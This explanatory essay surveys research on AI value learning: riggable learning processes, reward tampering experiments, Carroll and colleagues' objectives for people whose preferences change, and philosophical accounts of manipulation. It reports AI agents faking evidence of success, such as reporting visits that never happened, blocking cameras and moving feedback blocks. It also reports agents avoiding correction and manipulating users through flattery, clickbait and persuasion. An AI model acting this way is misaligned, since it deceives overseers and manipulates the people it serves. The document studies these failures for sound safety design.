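The counterfactual resident never met the assistant, so her standards leave out anything the real resident has learned from it. Suppose the assistant arranges an art class and the real resident discovers that she loves painting. She now rates a week of painting at 9, but without the class she would have rated it at 4. The assistant uses the 4, which gives it a reason to replace the class with something else. If she objects, the objection may carry no weight, because she would not have made it without the class. Everitt and colleagues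 acknowledge that the AI may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Sometimes there may be no counterfactual answer, for example if she would have died in a fall that the assistant prevented.

The choice of default policy also determines what the AI learns. In the grid, the repaired agent obeyed the mother because the default was to walk to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, his word would have been the correct goal. An uninfluenceable process stops the AI from choosing its goal, but the goal can still be a bad one. For example, the AI can't influence instructions sealed in an envelope an hour ago, but they might tell it to maximise smiles.

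There may be no fact about human values for the AI to learn. In the comments on Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable agents*, one person argued that people don't yet have settled values about the far future, and construct them through reflection. Another replied that our values must already be implicit in how our brains work, or we would have no reason to care where the reflection led. The first commenter then distinguished ambitious values, such as how the universe should be in the long run, from narrow ones, such as having a nice time now and staying in control of one's AI. On that view, the objection matters little for a care-home assistant, which mostly needs to know the narrow values.

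The designer also has to define "asking". Armstrong and colleagues note that an AI told to ask a parent needs to know what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, and they leave this problem open. If a resident answers a leading question, or answers while half asleep, her answer probably shouldn't count. If the definition allows such answers, a counterfactual based on a default policy of asking her every Sunday could already include the manipulation.

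### Correcting the goal later

Mistakes in these definitions are hard to fix afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the AI is running, the AI can influence their changes, so the process will almost certainly be riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable therefore means getting most of it right in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

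Everitt and colleagues study the same conflict as part of reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. One form is tampering with the reward function, either directly or through the feedback used to train that function. A riggable learning process gives an AI an incentive to tamper with feedback.

They illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects this so that diamonds earn +1 and rocks −1. The agent can also step on two special squares that switch each of these rewards between −1 and +1.

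| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judge the future by the present reward function, and plan for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judge the future by the present reward function, and plan as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
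| Treat the user's feedback as evidence of what she wants | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Use the reward function that would have resulted from simply visiting the user | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The bottom two designs are uninfluenceable. Treating feedback as evidence avoids the need for a counterfactual, but the designer has to specify in advance how the user's answers, including those the AI has distorted, relate to her real wishes. If that specification is wrong, the AI may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Both designs also give the AI a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. A care-home assistant could also read a resident's letters to learn her preferences, even if it never tried to change them.

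Planning as if the goal will never change makes an agent easy to correct, because it has no reason to prevent a correction or to bring one about. But the agent can't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if that process will never change. If the counterfactual turned out to be badly defined, people could then replace it without the AI resisting. This seems the most promising way to allow later correction, though the AI could still affect people's decision by accident.

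### Tampering with the evidence

Even a perfectly protected goal doesn't help if the AI can falsify the evidence about whether it has met that goal. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input to the reward function, and give the example of an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. In the care home, the assistant might accept that a resident wants visits, but report visits that never happened. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a related problem in a grid where agents water tomatoes. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of observed reward there, but only 3.41 of true reward.

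In 2012 Hibbard, who had earlier wanted machines to value smiling faces, proposed basing the reward on what the AI believes about the world instead of on what its sensors show. An assistant that has faked a visit presumably still believes that nobody came. Everitt and colleagues show that this can work, provided the reward function interprets the AI's beliefs correctly.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that requires neither counterfactuals nor access to the AI's beliefs. At each step, the AI takes one action but asks for approval of another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Suppose a resident would rate visits at 6 and old songs at 3, but playing the songs lifts her mood and adds 5 to any rating she gives at the time. If she rates whatever the assistant has just done, songs score 8 and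 visits score 6. If the assistant plays songs half the time and asks about an independently chosen activity, her good mood adds 2.5 on average to both ratings, so visits score 8.5 and songs score 5.5.

In their experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated room where the distance between two blocks represented the agents' feedback, so an agent could raise its score by moving a block. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector didn't help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84%. The best agent with decoupled approval tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, since a similar agent that asked for feedback only on its own actions tampered in 18%.

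The method assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. That may be roughly true of a good mood, but not of persuasion that makes a resident fonder of television in particular. The method also needs someone who can judge an action's long-term consequences before they happen.

Replacing that person with a trained model may be difficult. *MONA* (2025) combines approval from a far-sighted overseer with an AI that plans only a short way ahead. In one test, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. An agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9% of runs. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained model, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9%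 of runs. Heath's training runs were short, and an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat yet.

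## Choosing whose judgment counts after people change

Even if an AI can't rig what it learns, its designer has to decide whose standards it should learn, because the same person may judge the same life differently at different times. Suppose Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant can hold her to the first instruction or obey the second. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may also have soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, so that she now eats badly and is satisfied with her life.

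Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they compare eight rules for deciding which version of Alice counts. Each rule either rewards an AI for influence that people may not want or tends to leave the AI doing almost nothing.

### Adding the person to the model

Engineers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores a step, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

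- the states the world can be in
- the cognitive states the person can reach
- the actions open to the AI
- the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function scores every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober man can say how much he wants a friend to take his car keys if he gets drunk. When no policy is best by every reachable reward function, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

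They define influence as changing the probabilities of the different courses a person's cognitive state could take, compared with a policy of inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition covers deliberate persuasion, side effects, and preventing a change. If a widow would have recovered from her grief by spring, but her AI assistant's daily reminders keep her grieving, the assistant has influenced her even though she feels the same as before.

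Inaction is hard to define for an assistant that people talk to all day, because staying silent when someone says good morning also affects that person. In an example about a news site, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently.

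| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first Bob's standards imply that the AI should never show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the second Bob's standards imply that it should always show them. If the AI instead adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the first exposure scores −100, but Bob has changed by the next step, and each later exposure scores 100.

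| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows him theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, the AI therefore does better by influencing Bob. Concluding that Bob gains more than he loses, and that the AI should convert him, assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. It also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the natural Bob knew that his −100 would be outweighed, he could have said −1,000, and the converted Bob could answer with a bigger number.

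Adding up scores in this way can even lead the AI to choose an option that both versions of a person rank lower. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in one state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other state scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps starting in the first state, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains just by moving her into a state where she scores everything higher, much as it would if a resident's answer scale shifted upwards.

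### Longer and shorter horizons

An AI that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, which might suggest keeping its planning horizon short. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem that supports concern about long horizons. It covers a finite, predictable world in which a person has two possible cognitive states and one action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the scores she gives at the time will change her.

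This happens because the loss from changing someone is fixed, while the benefit grows with every further step. If persuading a resident to prefer television loses 60 points in quarrels and then gains an extra half point a day, it takes 120 days to make up the loss. An assistant that plans a month ahead won't do it, but one that plans a year ahead will. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies.

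Short horizons encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader scores ordinary news at 6 and a clickbait headline at 10, but clickbait leaves her disillusioned. She then scores everything at 2. An AI that plans one step ahead shows clickbait, because 10 is more than 6. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gives a total of 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, while showing only ordinary news gives 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

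An AI that plans for exactly three steps does even better by showing clickbait only at the last step, which earns 6 + 6 + 10 = 22. If it makes a new three-step plan before each recommendation, it never reaches the last step of a plan and keeps showing ordinary news.

A longer planning horizon may therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A recommender that plans further ahead can account for the downsides of clickbait, but it also has time to get people addicted. Carroll and colleagues constructed an example in which influence is optimal whenever the horizon is an odd number of steps and never when it is even.

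Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. If a system like this keeps retraining on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a long-term planner.

### Eight objectives

Choosing a horizon does not settle whose scores the AI should use. In the table, R(xₜ, θ) is the score the person would give, in state θ, to what happens at step t. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end.

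| Objective | What the AI maximises | Its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of R(xₜ, θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment judges it |
| Final | The sum of R(xₜ, θₙ) | People often judge best in hindsight |
| Initial | The sum of R(xₜ, θ₀) | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing the judge |
| Natural shifts | The sum of R(xₜ, θ), averaged over the states she might have been in at step t under inaction | People's standards can develop without the AI's influence |
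| Constrained | The sum of R(xₜ, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence her | It forbids influence outright |
| Myopic | R(xₜ, θₜ) for the present step only | The AI can't plan to change later scores |
| Privileged | The sum of R(xₜ, c), where c is one state that the designer trusts | It uses the person's judgment at its best |
| Unambiguously desirable | A policy that scores at least as well as inaction in every reachable state, and that no other such policy improves on | No version of the person loses |

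Carroll and colleagues compared them by working out what an optimal AI would do in several small examples. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man also called Derek. His one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10.

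| Objective | Bob, starting as he naturally is | Derek | The news reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news until the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ordinary news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
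| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the trusted state | Depends on the trusted state | Depends on the trusted state |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

### Trusting the later self

The real-time objective resembles what many recommender systems do when they maximise clicks, because people click according to how they feel at that moment. The final objective gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate. The real-time objective counts the 100 points Bob loses at the start, but under the final objective Bob's converted self scores everything, so converting him raises the total score even if there is only one step.

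In Derek's case, the AI keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. Derek therefore gives the final verdict after he has given up poetry and admires the poet's life again.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is similar, since they rate each answer after it has affected them. The analogy treats each word as a step and assumes the reader's opinion changes as she reads. This is a stretch, but it helps explain why such training can reward flattery. If we treat a whole answer as one step, the training looks more like the myopic objective.

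### Trusting the earlier self

An AI that judges everything by a person's initial standards can still have a reason to change that person. By Derek's initial standards, a life of poetry is worth having whatever the sacrifice, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues point out that pursuing the initial objective can do unlimited damage by the standards of the person who has to live with the result.

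The initial objective can also stop people from changing, an effect Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's standards on the first day might encourage the unhealthy thoughts he endorsed then, even if he was about to question them. Regular retraining may not help, because a person who has been kept in one state will probably say she wants to stay there.

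The natural shifts objective is close to the counterfactual survey of a resident who never met the assistant. It doesn't lock in the first day's standards. But without the AI, Derek would still dream of being a poet and the reader would still trust the headlines, so the AI makes the same mistakes as before.

A designer who privileges a person's judgment in one state needs a reason to trust it. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should go by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a person in that state and ask her, so the AI has to guess, as it does with informed desires. Picking a state also doesn't guarantee that the person will end up in it, since a designer who trusts the ambitious Derek's judgment will produce the unhappy Derek.

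### Ruling out influence

Only the constrained and unambiguously desirable objectives avoid bad results in all three columns, and they do so by always choosing inaction. Under the constrained objective, a care-home assistant couldn't introduce a resident to painting if she would come to love it, because that would change her.

The unambiguously desirable objective is more flexible. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the objective gives it no reason to prefer one.

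Such agreement will often be hard to find, because disagreement in any one of the states that the AI could bring about is enough for a veto. A more persuasive assistant can bring about more states, including some in which a resident hates things that are good for her now, so this rule allows it to do less.

Agreement between all versions of a person also doesn't guarantee that the person is happier. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than his daily target, so he drinks one when he aims for two. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. His score for his own day falls from −1 to −5, because he is now worried and still missing his target. Yet every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one, because each applies his own level of worry to both outcomes and the anxiety cancels out. The objective therefore permits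 the AI to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, though it is plainly a failure by a hedonist's standards.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she would be tired.

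Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so every objective treats the two alike. An objective that gets Diana off the sofa also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the states, actions and scores can do both.

The natural objection is that the model leaves out facts that would distinguish the two cases, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues agree that missing information is part of the problem, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and express it in people's scores.

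The objection is correct, but it means that a designer needs criteria for legitimate influence in addition to the scores, such as whether the AI changed the person by deceiving her. Even with such criteria, Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reason to want an evening without being told to exercise.

The model can also represent people's preferences about change itself only indirectly. Alice might accept becoming less health-conscious through her own experience but object to an AI making her so. Carroll and colleagues suggest addressing this by letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. They also assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. In practice it would have to learn both, which makes a real designer's problem harder.

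### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Philosophers have long asked how a person should make decisions when her values will change. Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate her life as a whole, from no particular time, and concluded that this isn't practically possible because people always judge from some point within their lives. He also discussed a "present aim" theory, on which it is rational to act on your current aims without giving special weight to later ones. This theory is close to the initial objective. An AI assistant doesn't live the person's life, so it could perhaps be neutral between her earlier and later selves even though she can't. It would still need a rule for weighing them.

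L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that the usual way of making decisions fails for some experiences. Her main example is an offer to become a vampire. You can't know what that is like until you are one, and the enthusiasm of friends who have already become vampires is poor evidence because they now have vampires' preferences. *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book of the same name, says she thinks the problem is "doubly serious" because you don't know how much you would value the experience, and having it may change what you value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an ordinary example of both problems.

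An AI with records of thousands of similar people might reduce the first difficulty, since it could predict how someone would feel about parenthood or a new country better than she could herself. The records wouldn't help with the second, because the AI could accurately forecast that the vampire will be delighted and still not know how much that delight should count.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

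The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade struggling to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he suggests treating a person as a kind of corporate body made up of past, present and future selves. On this view, a good decision maximises a weighted average of those selves' values.

A draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) shows why the later self shouldn't simply decide. In one example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and she will regret having written a book that falls short of them. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are, and she will regret not having written a book that would have met them.

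Deborah has the opposite problem. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty, and the risk would disappear if she waited three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. Her later approval would be sincere and unmanipulated, but it is a poor reason not to wait.

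To see how weights would work for an AI, take the care-home resident who would score a week of visits at 8 and a week of television at 5, but could be persuaded to score television at 9. Give her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest. If the assistant arranges visits and leaves her values alone, both selves score the week at 8. If it persuades her to love television and then provides it, the average is

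5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

This is higher than 8 only if w is below 0.25. Now suppose the only alternative to an art class is television, which she would score at 5 if nobody had persuaded her to like it. She would score painting at 4 before the class and 9 after it, for an average of 9 − 5w, which is higher than television's 5 if w is below 0.8. So for any w between 0.25 and 0.8, the average favors the class but not the persuasion.

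This is better than relying on either self alone, but the result depends on which alternatives are available. If the daughter can't visit, the assistant can offer an unpersuaded resident only a week of television, which scores 5, and persuading her to love it scores higher at every weight below 1. Weighting also can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because their numbers are the same.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew made real progress but raise two difficulties. If the AI recalculates the weights at each decision, it may start plans and then abandon them. A person's present values may already include how much she cares about her future selves, in which case the average counts those selves twice. Pettigrew's rule also requires scores from different selves to be comparable, which the example of the two Bobs gives reason to doubt.

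Pettigrew also discusses nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew considers the objection that they may approve only because the nudge changed their values, and he suggests requiring approval both before and after. The unambiguously desirable objective extends this requirement to every state a person could reach.

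### Values that keep moving

More recent work mostly agrees that an AI shouldn't hold people to their values at one moment. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes research in which AI systems respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind calculated what could happen otherwise in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, the values that best suit people's circumstances drift by an amount v at each step. People learn to follow at a rate w, while an assistant pulls them back towards its own picture of their values with strength α. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. In the long run, people lag behind their circumstances by

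v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the lag is 20v with no pull from the assistant, 40v when α is 0.1 and 120v when α is 0.5. But the gap between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, or 10v, whatever the value of α. An assistant holding someone back therefore seems to understand her just as well as one that isn't, and she has no reason to stop using it. In simulations with a large, sudden change in circumstances, people whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

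The model by Tomašev and colleagues assumes that one set of values best suits people's circumstances, so anyone who resists a bad social trend counts as badly adapted. The researchers say they are not making an ethical claim. Their results also favour assistants that update quickly, but the simulated assistants only pull people towards their own past values. An AI that gains from changing people in a particular direction could change them first and then update. Its picture of them would then be accurate, and its influence would be hard to see.

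Quick updating is also difficult in practice, because a change in someone's answers may be only random error. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that common training methods assume stable preferences, and recommends following the same people over time. Doing so can show that someone has changed, but not whether an AI caused the change.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on Carroll and colleagues' framework but object that the unambiguously desirable objective would often have an AI do nothing, and that influence is normal and unavoidable. They would have the AI improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it changes her. One limit is on conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. The AI estimates this conflict at each step and rejects any plan in which the total over time exceeds a set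 tolerance. Another limit rules out plans that would lead her, judging from her state at the end, to reject the course her life has taken.

This would permit much more than inaction, and the limit on inner conflict might have protected Derek, whose ambition and daily experience conflict. But requiring later approval has the same weakness as the final objective, since Alice ends up happy with her fast food and her case would meet the requirement. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far an AI may shift someone's beliefs and preferences. That limit would treat an hour of good teaching and an hour of skilful lying alike if they changed the person by the same amount.

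## Telling legitimate from illegitimate influence

People go to teachers, therapists and friends partly to change, and any AI that was useful in those roles would change them too, so a designer can't simply forbid influence. The designer needs a criterion based on how a change comes about, not just on how large it is. Influence that fails this criterion is illegitimate, which means it is objectionable because of how it works on a person, whatever its result.

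*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects the argument some people make that because influence is unavoidable, there is nothing wrong with choosing whichever influence suits one's purpose. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

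### Six cases

A criterion should give sensible answers about cases like these:

- Therapy: a man who is afraid of strangers sees a therapist, who explains the method and has him talk to someone new each week until the fear fades.
- Antidepressant: a woman chooses to take a drug after her doctor explains what it does, and she begins to care about her life again.
- Cult: a group cuts recruits off from their families and keeps them short of sleep until they adore its leader.
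- Feed: a video site shows a man whatever keeps him watching, and within weeks he is obsessed with jazz.
- Flattery: a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. It tells her she was right, as it tells nearly everyone, and she stops wanting to make up.
- Frightening argument: an assistant gives a smoker an accurate and vivid account of how people die of lung disease. He hadn't asked for it, but he is so scared that he quits.

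Most people would probably accept the therapy, the drug and the argument, and reject the cult and the flattery, but the feed is harder to judge.

### Choosing a change and being able to stop it

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they say that a government came to power legitimately, which doesn't mean that it governs well. She describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley, who had no opinion about jazz, becomes obsessed with it through a recommender system, as in the feed case.

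All three end up with the same value, so any difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann's criterion is how far the person determines the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. By this criterion, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is in between. Nobody coerced him, but he didn't set out to change, and the site may have encouraged compulsive watching that made it harder for him to stop and think.

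Daniel's case also suggests an answer to Paul's puzzle about becoming a vampire. Daniel acts on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of something good that he can't yet fully appreciate. He therefore doesn't have to judge jazz by his old standards or by the ones he will have later.

Ammann's criterion is too strict in some ways. Someone might want a change both before and after it happens, even though they couldn't have stopped halfway, just as a person might sensibly cross a rope bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones, which seems a reasonable choice for an AI that talks to millions of people.

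The criterion is too lenient about flattery, because being able to stop protects people only if they can tell they have a reason to. The woman started the conversation and could have closed the app at any time. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as disempowering, most users were also asking for what they got.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

In an example from Noggle's survey, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what makes such tactics manipulative.

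One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because Tonya still thinks about what to do whichever tactic Irving uses. If we widen it to cover every non-rational influence, it also counts dressing up for an interview and asking someone to imagine being in another person's place as manipulation. Neither version gives a clear answer about the antidepressant, because the pill doesn't work by giving the woman reasons, but she had good reasons for taking it. The answer depends on whether we examine the drug or her decision.

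Another proposal treats manipulation as trickery. In 1996, Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should fit the situation. This explains why the frightening argument seems acceptable, because fear is an appropriate response to real danger. If the assistant had exaggerated the danger, it would have manipulated the smoker, even if quitting did him just as much good.

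*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one and credits it with avoiding counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but rejects it. One difficulty is that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't have to trick anyone. A patient who understands her situation perfectly may take a drug only because her doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she doesn't. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation. Noggle has more recently tried to unify trickery and pressure by arguing that people who give in to such pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgment.

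To apply this to an AI, a designer has to decide whose standard defines a mistake. If the standard is the influencer's own, an AI that rates watching television as the best life for everyone would never count as manipulating anyone into loving television. If the standard is objective, the designer needs to know which desires are correct, which raises the same disputes as lists of goods.

An AI may also have no intentions in the human sense. A program that tries out different notifications and keeps the ones that work could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation covers such programs, because he argues that manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. An assistant rewarded for what a resident decides fits this description, since it gets the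 same reward whether it persuades with good reasons or bad ones. An inspector could discover this from the reward function without working out what the assistant intended.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will succeed. He thinks we call influence manipulative when it resembles operating a machine, and that many features contribute to the resemblance, such as secrecy and exploiting a weakness. He sees no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. That may be true of the word as ordinarily used, but an AI designer still has to decide which influence to penalise.

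### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They illustrate the idea with a woman who loves martinis but knows she shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they haven't manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. But suppose they know she worries about her weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will come across them. If she stays sober because of the articles, her friends have manipulated her into the better decision.

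Critics object that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative but hardly secret. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who can't resist such pressure has been coerced, while one who could have resisted has acted on bad reasons. This may save the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to stop an AI from nagging people, whether or not nagging counts as manipulation.

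The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how much a person has to know before an influence stops being hidden. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't usually explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it doesn't need to, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. They count an influence as hidden when it works in a way that makes ordinary assumptions like this one wrong.

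By that standard, a flattering chatbot influences people covertly. Someone who asks for advice assumes the answer depends on the facts of her case, and Cheng and colleagues found that people can mistake flattery for objectivity. Disclosure would help here, but it would help less with the feed. The site could put "we choose videos that keep you watching" at the top of every page, and the man might still watch just as much.

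### Asking the person

A designer could instead ask people whether they accept a change. Most recruits would refuse beforehand to be changed as the cult intends, but the smoker might also refuse to hear about lung disease. Asking afterwards doesn't separate the two cases, because the smoker and the cult's members are all grateful. Pettigrew suggests requiring approval both before and after, which is safer than requiring either alone but still blocks the frightening argument about lung disease if the smoker refuses to hear it.

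The philosopher John Christman proposed a different question in 1991, which is whether the person would have resisted the change if she had seen how it was happening. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
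2. Her lack of resistance does not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The woman in the flattery case would probably stop trusting the chatbot's verdict if she learned that the chatbot would have taken her sister's side had her sister asked first, so her new wish to avoid her sister fails the first condition. Members of the cult might watch a recording of their conversion and approve of all of it, but exhaustion and isolation inhibit reflection, so their approval doesn't count.

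Indoctrination can also taint people's judgments about their own desires. We might check those judgments against further ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that this leads to an infinite regress. Christman's second condition is meant to stop the regress, but it relies on knowing what inhibits reflection. Sumner's autonomy requirement has the same problem. Sleep deprivation clearly inhibits reflection, but it is harder to say whether a friendly voice that agrees with someone all day does.

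An AI could also change someone in fifty steps, each too small for her to object to, and produce a result she would have fought if she had seen it coming. The designer should therefore apply the test to the whole change as well as to each step.

### What an informed person would accept

The last candidate criterion counts influence as legitimate if the person would accept it given all the relevant information. This handles flattery and forged letters well, but raises the familiar problem of which version of the person to inform. A cult member who learned every fact about the cult might still judge those facts by the values it gave her, while the person she was before she joined would be horrified.

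Kanwal and Tran's limits on AI influence include a more modest rule, which would forbid any action that an AI expects to increase the factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that her daughter will visit this month, and the true chance is 70%, her error is 50 percentage points. Persuading her that the chance is 10% would raise the error to 60 points and break the rule, while persuading her that it is 60% would reduce the error to 10 points. The rule applies only to facts, so an assistant could still tell her that she was morally right to quarrel.

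### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies each criterion to the six cases as described. Some entries are debatable, and changing a detail of a case can change the result. For example, therapy would fail the openness test if the therapist concealed the method.

| Criterion | Therapy | Anti-depressant | Cult | Feed | Flattery | Frightening argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person chose the change and can stop it | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Unclear |
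| It doesn't bypass reason | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Unclear |
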